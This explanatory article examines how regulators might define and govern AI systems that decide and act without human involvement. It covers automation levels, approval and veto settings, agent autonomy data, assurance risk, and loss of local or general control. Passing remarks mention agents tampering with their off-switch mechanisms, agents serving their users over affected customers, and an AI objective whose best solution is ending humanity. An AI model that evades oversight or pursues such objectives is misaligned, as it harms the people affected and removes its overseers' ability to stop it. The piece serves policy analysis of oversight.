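# Self-executive AI systems: regulating AI that acts without human involvement

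## What is a self-executive AI system?

A self-executive AI system is an AI system that can take decisions without human involvement. An advisory system only informs or recommends, and a person makes the final decision. The difference often lies less in the software than in what people connect it to. Suppose an online shop trains a model to assess refund requests. The shop can show the model's recommendation to an employee, who reads the request, decides whether to refuse it, and answers the customer. Or it can connect the same model to its payment and e-mail systems, so that a refusal goes out within seconds, before any employee has considered the request. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second an incorrect refusal directly denies a customer a refund.

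This matters to regulators because most regulation assumes that somebody is in the employee's position. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators hold people responsible for what they control, and that an AI system can break the link between control and responsibility if it makes and implements decisions without anyone intervening.

The term comes from Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), a legal paper on how lawmakers should state which systems a regulation covers. Schuett defines automated decision-making as "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement" and suggests calling systems with this ability self-executive. He first posted the paper in September 2019 as "A legal definition of AI", and the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* published a revised version under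 the current title in 2023.

The definition is borrowed from data protection law. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), in which the EU's data protection regulators explained parts of the General Data Protection Regulation, use the same words to define *solely* automated decision-making. If a bank's staff consult a computed credit score but still weigh the case properly before granting a mortgage, the Working Party treats the decision as partly automated. It also falls outside Schuett's category, since a person is involved. The guidelines illustrate the distinction with two online loan applications. In one, a human decides whether to grant the loan, using a profile that a machine produced. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the decision automatically, with no meaningful human assessment beforehand.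 Only the algorithm's decision is solely automated. A decision can be solely automated even if it uses data the applicant typed in, such as answers to a questionnaire, because only human involvement in making the decision counts.

Schuett's definition covers making a decision but does not mention carrying it out. Reed and colleagues include both in what they call full autonomy, where the AI makes decisions and puts them into effect without human approval. Carrying out a decision with no human step in between can be called automated execution. The word "self-executive" arguably fits the combination of decision and execution better than it fits Schuett's own definition, because a system does not execute its decisions if they wait for a clerk to process them. There are many degrees between suggesting an action and completing it, but the two refund systems fall clearly on opposite sides.

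The word is still rare. Laws and official guidance mostly use the terms "automated decisions" or "autonomy", which are not interchangeable. "Automated decisions" is close to Schuett's meaning. The European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, refers to decisions "taken by a computer system without human input" on its page *Automated decision making, profiling and Online tracking*.

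"Autonomy" is a less exact match. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, interpret this as requiring only some reasonable degree of independence of action. An expert system that takes a person's input and produces a recommendation on its own meets that standard. On that reading, both refund systems can be autonomous, including the one that only advises. Technical writers sometimes mean much more by the word. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of competing definitions, includes an account that divides autonomy into perception, reflection, planning, goal management and self-adaptation, very little of which is needed by a program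 that refuses refunds.

### Material scope, and the trouble with "AI"

A regulation has to specify what it covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when it takes effect. Lawyers call the first of these its material scope. The duties in a law have no effect on systems outside that scope. Drafters usually set the scope with one clause that names what the regulation applies to and a definition elsewhere that explains the term. The reach of a regulation that "applies to AI" therefore depends on how it defines AI.

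Schuett argues that nobody has defined AI in a way that suits regulators. People use the term for systems that play games, write text, fake videos, predict the structure of proteins or diagnose eye diseases, and the risks of these systems have little in common. A definition broad enough for all of them is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases that need no regulation, such as a program that plays a board game. Definitions can also be under-inclusive and miss cases that do need regulation. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians may not qualify, even though regulators should worry about it. Over- and under-inclusiveness are two of six tests that Schuett sets for legal definitions.

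Some of the difficulty in defining AI predates the current wave of regulation. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) traces how the meaning of the term has changed. Chess was once a yardstick of machine intelligence. Computers played passably by the 1960s and beat the world's best player in 1997, and people then concluded that chess did not require intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Scherer thinks defining AI by its goals does not help much, because "goal" is as hard to define as "intelligence". If a goal is any end that someone can state specifically, then even a stamping machine has a goal. Scherer gave up on the problem and adopted a definition he called circular, under which AI means machines that can perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human performed them.

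European lawmakers kept the term anyway. The AI Act's final definition, which came after Schuett's revised text, has seven elements, and the decisive one is that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the definition covers early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which were built from rules and facts that specialists encoded. It excludes programs that follow only rules written by people to execute operations automatically, as well as some systems based on linear or logistic regression, two long-established statistical methods. These distinctions may be a defensible way to classify software, but they don't help a regulator much in judging who might get hurt.

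In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) compared data on 163 automated decision-making systems from government agencies in New South Wales with the EU AI Act and the state's own AI assessment framework. Three-fifths of the systems that counted as high-risk under the state framework did not meet the EU definition of AI. The researchers had only brief descriptions of the systems, so they may have misclassified some, and their data cover only the public sector of one Australian state. But the gap is large, and simple automation has caused harm in well-known cases such as Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly raised debts against people on welfare.

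The AI Act's risk categories answer much of the complaint that its definition of AI is over-inclusive. The Act reserves its most detailed requirements for high-risk uses, so a harmless game does not have to meet them even if it counts as AI. But the categories do not solve under-inclusiveness, because they apply only to systems that meet the definition.

### Technical approach, application and capability

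Schuett's alternative is to leave the word out and name the things that cause the risk. He sorts these into three kinds:

- the technical approach, or how developers built the system. His example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal;
- the application, or what people use it for, such as facial recognition;
- the capability, or what the system is able to do, such as physically interacting with its environment.

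Schuett lists automated decision-making as a capability, alongside physical interaction and the ability to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A system can have some of these capabilities without the others. A remote-controlled robot arm moves real objects but makes no decisions. A spam filter makes decisions without a human, but hardly any of them have a legal effect. A system that rejects loan applications by itself makes automated decisions with significant effects, but doesn't interact with the physical world.

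A scope clause cannot consist of a capability alone, because it must also specify what has that capability. In the 2019 version of the paper, where the three kinds were called design, use case and capability, Schuett recommended combining two to four elements in most definitions. One of his example clauses would apply to reinforcement learning agents that can interact physically with their environment and make automated decisions. Schuett hoped to avoid over-inclusive laws by combining elements, since each added element narrows the scope, but he thought that definitions with more than four would quickly become unworkable.

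He also suggested giving different parts of one law different scopes. A regulation might apply to all software for medical diagnosis, one of its chapters only to systems that use certain kinds of machine learning, and a single provision only to systems that can perform surgery. The term "self-executive" could then be used to set where stricter duties begin within a law, rather than whether the law applies at all.

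Schuett counts the ability to decide alone as a source of risk because he connects it with two dangers. Both concern the operator, the person or organisation that runs a system and is responsible for supervising it. One is assurance risk, which stems from an operator's inability to understand and control a system while it is running. The name comes from technical safety research, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides into robustness (staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), specification (behaving as the designer intended) and assurance.

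Scherer describes two kinds of the other danger, loss of control. A loss of local control occurs when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and a loss of general control occurs when no human can. If the shop's staff could not stop the refund system but the company that hosts it could, that would be a loss of local control only.

### Acting without learning, and capability without acting

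A system can act alone without being able to learn, though people often confuse the two abilities. The Working Party's guidelines give the example of an authority that imposes speeding fines purely on the evidence of speed cameras. These are automated decisions, but they require only a fixed rule that compares the measured speed with the limit. Such a system need not even count as AI: if people wrote all the rules, the AI Act's definition excludes the software, even though it still issues fines automatically.

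"Learning" can also mean two things. Developers may train a model before anyone uses it, or the model may keep changing in use. The AI Act calls the second kind "adaptiveness", and the Commission treats it as optional. A refund model that the shop trained on past cases and then froze can refuse refunds for years without learning anything more. Scherer points out that the behaviour of a system that keeps learning depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves its designers, which they cannot foresee. This problem also arises with an advisory system that keeps learning, but not with a speed camera.

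The other confusion is between acting and being capable. Scherer describes C-Path, a machine learning program for cancer pathology. In a large study of breast cancer, it found that features of the tissue around a tumour were a better guide to prognosis than features of the cancerous cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. The result was impressive, but the output was still a prognosis, which changes nothing for a patient until somebody acts on it. Even a machine that could answer any question better than any expert would be advisory, not self-executive, as long as it only answered and people decided what to do. It might be dangerous for other reasons, for instance if people came to follow its answers without thinking.

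Developers can fairly easily give current AI systems the ability to act. Reed and colleagues describe agentic AI as a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, with some additions. The user sets a goal and the system works out how to reach it. It can call on software tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly on outside systems, for example by starting transactions or making payments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes this from older automation because a probabilistic model generates an agent's plan as it goes along, while a rule-based program follows steps that somebody set in advance. Some self-executive systems, such as speed cameras, are very predictable, but an AI agent that can act in this way is particularly unpredictable.

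Businesses have begun to try out such agents. The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026) describes two experiments by the startup Andon Labs, which put one AI agent in charge of a small café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs wanted to test whether AI can run real businesses without human oversight. The shop took in more than $1,000 in its first four days.

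"Self-executive" describes what a system is able to do, whether or not it is entitled to do it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the technical definition of an agent does not require legal authority either. If the shop's refund model can send refusals because an engineer left a permission switched on by mistake, the system is self-executive even if the management did not intend it to be.

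## Where does advice end and action begin?

A refund system that only shows an employee its recommendation is at one end of a scale, and one that sends refusals by itself is at the other. In between, a system might prepare a refusal and wait for an employee to approve it with a click, or tell staff about the refusal and send it unless somebody objects. A regulator who wants stricter rules for systems that act has to decide where on this scale a system starts to act.

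### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers have worked with such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for machines that people control remotely under the sea. The levels of driving automation are a later example. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by dividing a task into four stages. In the refund example they look like this:

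- Gathering information: collecting the order, the delivery record and the customer's message.
- Analysing it: estimating how likely it is that the claim is genuine.
- Selecting a decision: settling on a refund or a refusal.
- Carrying it out: sending the e-mail and closing the request.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. C-Path, the cancer pathology program, automates analysis and leaves the choice of treatment to doctors. The authority that issues speed-camera fines has automated all four stages.

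Automating only the early stages can influence the outcome. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists data filtering as a form of automation in its own right. If the refund software leaves the customer's photographs of the broken goods out of its summary, the employee who reads the summary may well refuse the refund, even though the software recommended nothing.

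Parasuraman and his co-authors combined the stages with ten levels, which they applied mainly to selecting and carrying out decisions. The FAA standard contains a plain-language version of the list. From the lowest level to the highest, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The system gives no help.
2. It presents all the options.
3. It presents a short list of options.
4. It recommends one option.
5. It carries out the recommended option if the person approves.
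6. It gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it.
10. It acts entirely on its own.

Up to level 4, nothing happens until a person acts. At level 5, the system carries out the action, but only if a person approves. The important change comes at level 6, where the system acts unless a person objects. If the employee is at lunch, it goes ahead, whereas a level 5 system would wait. From level 7 upwards, nobody gets a chance to stop the individual action, and the levels differ only in what people learn about it afterwards.

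The FAA recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. It accepts high levels of automation for tasks with relatively little of either. Read strictly, this advice means that a system should not carry out a high-stakes action even after a person approves it. One reason for such caution is that someone who has to carry out an action by hand gets another chance to notice a mistake, while clicking "approve" takes about a second.

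### The refund system in five settings

Suppose the shop's model has processed a request and its output points towards a refusal. The shop could have set up the system in any of five ways.

| Setting | Who decides | Who executes | What the employee can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis only: the screen shows how likely the claim is to be genuine | The employee | The employee | The refusal, which does not exist until the employee writes it |
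| Recommendation: the screen also shows "refuse" | The employee | The employee | The refusal, by disregarding the recommendation |
| Action after approval | The employee | The system | The refusal, by saying no or by doing nothing |
| Action unless someone vetoes it within ten minutes | The system, unless the employee steps in | The system | The refusal, but only during the ten minutes |
| Action with a report afterwards | The system | The system | Only future refusals, by changing the settings or switching the system off |

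The last four settings correspond to levels 4 to 7. The analysis-only setting has no exact place on the list because it automates the first two stages and stops before proposing any options.

Approval and veto both let an employee stop any refusal, but they differ when there are more refusals than the employee can check. Say the model proposes 300 refusals in a ten-hour day, and the only employee on duty needs four minutes to check each one and so can check 150. If the system needs approval, the other 150 customers wait, and the backlog grows every day until the shop hires somebody or the employee starts checking less carefully. If the system only allows a veto, the other 150 refusals go out unread. If requests also come in at night, when nobody is working, all of those refusals go out unread too. The same setting can therefore provide more or less human control depending on staffing.

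If the system reports a refusal afterwards, the employee can still overrule it and pay the refund. This corrects the shop's records, but the customer may already have thrown the goods away or missed a bill for lack of the money. How much a later correction helps depends on the action. For example, a shop can more easily pay a refund it wrongly refused than recover one it wrongly paid.

Under Schuett's definition, action after approval seems to be advisory, because a human still makes the final decision even though the system carries it out. The veto setting is harder to classify, because an employee who reads a refusal and lets the ten minutes pass has arguably made a decision. But Schuett defines the element as the ability to decide without human involvement, and a system that can refuse a refund while the whole staff is asleep has that ability, however closely people watch it during the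 day. On that reading, the veto setting is self-executive, and the line falls between levels 5 and 6.

Schuett sees an advantage in capabilities because a law can often define them in binary terms, such as whether a system can manipulate its physical environment. The ten levels are consistent with this, since a legislator can set a threshold anywhere on a scale. But the law would have to state whether a missed chance to object counts as human involvement, which Schuett's one-sentence definition leaves open.

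### When deciding and executing come apart

In the table, the approval setting has different answers under "who decides" and "who executes". Schuett's definition concerns the decision, but his term "self-executive" suggests the execution. In many systems the same party does both, but in some ordinary cases one party decides and another executes.

A person can make a decision and leave a machine to carry it out. For example, an employee might filter the requests to show those from customers who missed the return deadline, select all 200 and click "refuse". The software then e-mails the customers and closes their requests. The system is not self-executive under the definition because a human made the decision, but no human acts between the click and its effects. If a fault in the date filter has put the wrong customers on the list, the shop will probably find out from their complaints.

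Conversely, a human may carry out a decision that a system has effectively made. Suppose the shop instructs its staff to refuse every request that the model scores below 40. A clerk sees a score of 37, enters "refused" and posts a letter. The clerk carries out every step but has no influence on the outcome, which the score determines. Under Schuett's definition this system could well be self-executive, even though it takes no action itself. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way about credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

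Reed and colleagues consider who is responsible in the clerk's case. In their view, an AI system that only analyses and presents information does not change who answers to the regulator, because a human makes the final decision, at least in theory. They see a clear risk that people will eventually rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions, but they leave it to the regulated firm to counter that risk through training and organisation. So the shop remains responsible for the clerk's refusals, even if the AI really decided them.

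Whether automated decision-making or automated execution matters more depends on the purpose of the law. If lawmakers worry about arbitrary refusals, they should care about the clerk with the score of 37, because the machine made the judgement about the customer and the clerk only signed it. If they worry about damage that spreads before anyone can react, the batch of 200 is the better example. A law that used only the word "self-executive" might leave both cases unclear. It would be clearer to call the first automated decision-making and the second automated execution, and to say when a rule requires both.

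### Goals, solutions and AI agents

The ten levels suit a system that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. But an AI agent makes many different decisions to reach one result, and the person in charge may have made only the first.

Reed and colleagues say that the user, who sets the goal, keeps goal autonomy, while the agent receives solution autonomy, the power to choose the means and to change them as new information comes in. Suppose the shop's manager tells an agent to clear the backlog of refund requests without losing regular customers. Without the manager selecting any of the steps, the agent might look up past purchases, email customers to ask for photographs, pass the photographs to another AI system for checking, offer vouchers to some people and refuse others. If nobody answers its emails, it can try a different plan.

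When a manager sets an agent's goal and the agent decides to refuse a particular customer, the refusal is probably the decision that matters under Schuett's definition. A manager who has never heard of the customer is hardly involved in refusing her, so an agent can be self-executive even though a human set its goal.

The distinction is useful, but goals and solutions are not always easy to separate. The manager did not specify who counts as a regular customer, or how many vouchers would be too many. The agent has to fill in these gaps, and in doing so it partly sets the goal. Reed and colleagues also warn that an agent may put its user's aims above the interests of others, such as customers. For example, refusing every request from a first-time buyer would clear much of the backlog without losing any regular customers. Delegation makes goals and solutions even harder to separate. An agent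 that hands part of its work to a second AI system gives that system a goal, so the human has goal autonomy only over the original instruction.

### The person's role over a whole task

For an agent, it may make more sense to ask what role the person keeps over the task as a whole. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with a single agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

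When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search terms or summarising a report the user has opened. (Elsewhere, "operator" means the person or organisation responsible for running the system.) When the user is a collaborator, the user and the agent share the work. The user might hand over the reading, keep the data analysis, and take over the agent's part whenever it goes wrong. When the user is a consultant, the agent takes the lead, proposing a plan and asking for the user's expertise and preferences along the way. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.

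The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or has reached a step that requires consent. It displays its plan but does not wait for comments, and it chooses which datasets to download and analyse. An observer can read a log of what the agent is doing, but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch that stops everything.

The approver's role is weaker than level 5 on the older scale, where the person approves each action. The user approves only certain actions, some of which they may have specified beforehand, and the agent takes all others without asking. The same agent is therefore at level 5 for a few of its actions and at level 7 or above for the rest. It also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need consent, and Feng and colleagues list doing this reliably as an open problem.

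They treat autonomy as something developers can choose separately from an agent's capabilities. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. This capacity depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance as autonomy rises. That is sensible for two agents with the same tools, but the calculator agent shows that autonomy alone does not indicate how much harm an agent could do.

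Changing the user's role from approver to observer does not always add much risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that first needs a user's simple approval. The second might seem safer in a test that runs both agents without a user, because it would earn nothing. In practice the risks are similar, since the user can start the second agent with one click.

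The "user" in their scheme can be another AI system, which fits badly with legal definitions. An agent could then request and receive approval before every important step without any human having looked at the task. Under a law based on human involvement, approval would count only if it came from a person.

### One approval, hundreds of actions

An agent's level of autonomy is often just a setting. *The AI Agent Index* (MIT, 2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5. It puts business agents at levels 1 to 2 while customers are designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are deployed. A regulator who saw such a product only at the design stage would underestimate its autonomy.

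Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used to ask the user before each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from its developer, the AI company Anthropic, announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans would start in a mode in which an automated check reviews actions instead and blocks those it classifies as risky. In October Anthropic extended the default to most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back with a keystroke, and the software returns to asking them after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. The agent can therefore switch between acting alone and acting after approval several times in an afternoon. The automated check may well stop dangerous actions, but an action that only the check has reviewed still happens without human involvement.

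Even when the agent asked for permission by default, a person did not necessarily consider each action, because users could write rules that approved whole classes of commands in advance. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and many of the rules let practically any command through. The agent may then carry out hundreds of actions under that one decision. It is unclear whether a human has approved the last of them, since the user agreed to it in a sense but without knowing what it would be.

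The alternative is to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic found that users rejected 3% of requests to permit a single action but 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. Perhaps most single actions were harmless and reasonable to approve. But the difference could also arise if people made their decision when they reviewed the plan and treated the later requests as a formality. If so, counting approvals would be a poor way for a law to measure human involvement.

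People also tend to move along the scale as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the period before the default changed, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from something like approval to something like a veto, but the agent does not pause for ten minutes to let them object, so they have to notice the problem while it is working. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

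Anthropic also examined the tool calls (single operations performed through software) of other companies' agents that use its models. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls without access to any human review elsewhere in a customer's system, so the figures are rough. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people are least likely to approve individual actions on the tasks where agents take the most actions.

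## What is assurance risk, and why does automated execution increase it?

Safety researchers use "assurance" to mean that the people in charge can follow what a system is doing and stop it when something goes wrong. If they can, it matters less that nobody approves each action. Assurance is part of Schuett's case for treating self-executive systems differently. The 2019 version of his paper linked automated decision-making only to loss of control. The revised version added "other assurance risks", which makes loss of control one assurance risk among several. But Schuett gives the link a single sentence and doesn't explain why acting alone should make a system harder to understand or control.

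When the shop's refund model sends refusals by itself, more can go wrong before anybody understands what is happening, because the employee who used to read the cases, and might have noticed a pattern, no longer reads them. This is true even though the model is no harder to understand than when it only makes recommendations.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

The scheme behind the term divides technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed it in September 2018, in the first post on the safety research blog of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the blog on the forum LessWrong.

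Specification concerns the gap between what people want and what they get. Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems* describes three versions of a specification: the ideal (what people want), the design (the blueprint developers use) and the revealed (how the finished system behaves). The shop wants to refuse dishonest claims, and its design is a model that imitates staff's past refusals. If staff refused rude customers more readily, the finished system may penalise rudeness, which the shop never wanted.

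The CSET researchers Arnold and Toner later classified AI accidents under the same three headings. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021) reports that they describe a robustness failure as a malfunction caused by abnormal or unexpected inputs. In January, for instance, the shop might hear from many people who received its goods as presents and have no order number. A model trained only on messages from buyers may handle these requests badly.

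Assurance is about whether people can tell when a system goes wrong and do something about it, while specification and robustness are about whether it goes wrong in the first place. Ortega and Maini divide assurance into monitoring, which means inspecting a system to analyse and predict its behaviour, and enforcement, which means building mechanisms that control and restrict it. Monitoring includes research on interpretability (making a model's workings understandable to people), and enforcement includes research on interruptibility (making sure people can stop a system).

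Some later accounts of assurance include understanding a system but leave out controlling it. CSET's overview says only that assurance seeks to establish that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a follow-up from the same centre, accordingly presents interpretability as a means to assurance. Schuett cites the original account and includes both understanding and control. His version is more useful to a regulator, because on CSET's wording a shop that could explain every refusal would have assurance even if it had no way to stop them.

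Engineers also use "assurance" in an older sense. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes it as gathering evidence and structuring it in a logical argument, so that decision makers know how much confidence to place in a system. Much of that work happens before anyone switches the system on, whereas Schuett's assurance risk arises while it is running. A firm could have excellent evidence that a system is safe but no way to stop it.

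### Understanding and control

Understanding a system can mean knowing what it does or knowing why it does it. The shop needs only a daily count to notice that refusals have doubled since Tuesday, but somebody has to look at the refused cases, and perhaps inside the model, to find out why.

Systems also differ in how much control operators have over them. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, distinguish whether an operator can halt a system in use, modify it, or change its goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets a more demanding standard for AI agents. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. It recommends a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down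 to shutting it off completely. An off-switch alone would not meet this standard, because it can't redirect an agent's work or undo it.

A system can have one of these abilities without the other. Suppose the shop's courier changes the format of its tracking numbers. The model can no longer match returned parcels to orders, so the system starts refusing refunds to customers who have sent their goods back.

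- If the shop has both understanding and control, an employee sees the jump in refusals, finds the cause in the refused cases, and sets the system to make recommendations only until an engineer has fixed it.
- If it has understanding but no control, the employee knows exactly what is wrong, but only the software supplier can change the settings, and its support desk is closed until Monday.
- If it has control but no understanding, there is a working off-switch, but the only screen in the office shows how many requests the system has closed. That number looks excellent, so nobody touches the switch.
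- If it has neither, the shop learns of the problem from angry customers and then has to wait for the supplier.

An employee who can only watch the system can still warn customers, and one who can only switch it off can act on a hunch. But switching it off also stops the refunds it was handling correctly, so most employees will want a good reason first, which requires some understanding of what the system is doing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reports a similar distinction from earlier work, in which oversight means monitoring what others do, with or without intervening, while control requires both observation and the capacity to act directly. By that definition, employees who can switch the system off but don't know when to do so would not have control.

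### How operators lose control

Scherer lists several ways in which people may lose control of an AI system: a malfunction, such as a corrupted file or damaged input equipment; a security breach; the computer's ability to respond faster than humans; and flawed programming. He finds flawed programming the most interesting, because people can lose control as an unintended result of a deliberate design choice. For example, the shop might have its system retry any failed payment so that customers don't have to wait. If the bank's confirmations stop arriving, the system could pay the same people over and over. Scherer adds that people may find it hard to regain control of a system designed to learn and adapt.

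Unlike the other causes, speed can create assurance risk without any fault, because a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still act faster than anyone can follow. Speed matters most in systems that act rather than advise. An advisory system with a corrupted file may give bad advice very quickly, but employees still have to act on it.

When the supplier's desk is closed, the shop loses only local control. Scherer regards a loss of general control as a far greater public risk, though not necessarily a significant one if the system's objectives match those of the public. He doubts that people can easily ensure such a match. He quotes an example from a standard textbook, in which the best solution for a system with the objective of minimising human suffering might be to end the human race. A regulator can respond to a local loss by finding whoever still has control and ordering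 them to use it, but this is impossible after a general loss because nobody has control.

Scherer specifies who has lost control but does not define control itself. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in much of the literature and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever obstacles arise; and subsystems whose goals fit the overall one. The loop can fail at any stage. Signals may arrive late, people may be unable to decide, or they may take the right action at the wrong time.

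Scherer asks whether people can control the system, while Chin and colleagues ask whether people can achieve what they want. The answers may differ if, for example, the shop's staff can switch off the refund system at any moment but learn of trouble only from a report each Friday. In Scherer's sense, they still control the system. But they cannot reliably give customers the refunds they are owed, so they have lost some control under Chin and colleagues' broader definition, even though the AI has not gained any.

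The broader definition is better for explaining accidents because it includes late signals and slow reactions, but it would make a poor legal test. A courier strike could also stop the shop from achieving its goals, and Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree that depends on whose goals are at stake. Under Scherer's definition, a court can at least ask whether a particular operator could still stop or direct a particular system.

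### Errors that take effect at once

When a system only advises, a mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. An employee may catch the mistake, and even one who doesn't can act on only so many mistakes in a day. Automated execution removes both the check and the delay. Mistakes take effect as the system makes them and keep accumulating until someone has noticed and stopped it. As a rough formula:

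Loss before stopping = actions per hour × share wrong × loss per wrong action × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the shop's system pays 200 refunds an hour, 5% of them go to people who are not entitled to them, and each wrong refund costs €40. The shop then loses €400 an hour. If staff take six hours to notice and another half an hour to stop the system, the shop loses €2,600 in total.

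Each half of assurance shortens one of the times in brackets. Better understanding shortens the time to detect, and better control shortens the time to stop. Detection matters more here, because halving the time to detect would save €1,200, while halving the time to stop would save €100. Having somebody check a sample of refunds every hour would therefore help this shop more than a prominent stop button.

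The formula can also be used to compare the system with an employee. An employee who spends four minutes on each request handles 15 an hour. Even if this person misses every mistake, the shop loses only €30 an hour, or €195 over the same six and a half hours. The slow pace limits the loss, but it also leaves another 185 customers an hour waiting. With 14 such employees the shop could keep up, and slowness would no longer limit the loss. However, with 14 people reading cases, one of them might well notice that something was wrong.

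The formula leaves out several things that can matter more than what it includes, such as whether anybody can undo the action. The shop may recover some wrong refunds, so its true loss may average less than €40 per wrong refund, but other effects are permanent. An agent's errors can also compound from one step to the next, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. For example, an agent that misreads an address in its first step may carry out every later step correctly, but for the wrong person.

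Another omission is that errors can be correlated. Fourteen employees make somewhat different mistakes, whereas one model tends to repeat the same mistake in every similar case. An average error rate of 5% could mean a few mistakes every hour, or 19 perfect days followed by one on which every refund is wrong. On that day the formula gives €52,000, although staff would presumably notice such a failure sooner.

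Harm may also continue after the system stops. E-mails are already in people's inboxes, and other programs may have acted on the system's decisions. Stopping the system also halts the 190 correct refunds it makes each hour, along with the 10 wrong ones. In some settings, stopping is dangerous. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a system people rely on to prevent harm, for example in an energy grid, needs a fail-safe mechanism and spare capacity in case it fails.

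They also count long periods of operation without a reset as a safety concern, because these give a system more time to drift from its specification, lose a component or meet unfamiliar conditions. The share of wrong actions in the formula may then rise while the shop still relies on an old measurement.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended automated trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

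The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The router still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

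In July 2012 Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had formerly switched on Power Peg, an old function Knight meant to delete at the same time. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

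From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders no matter how many it had already filled.

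The router made four million trades in 154 stocks while handling just 212 customer orders, averaging nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight found that it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

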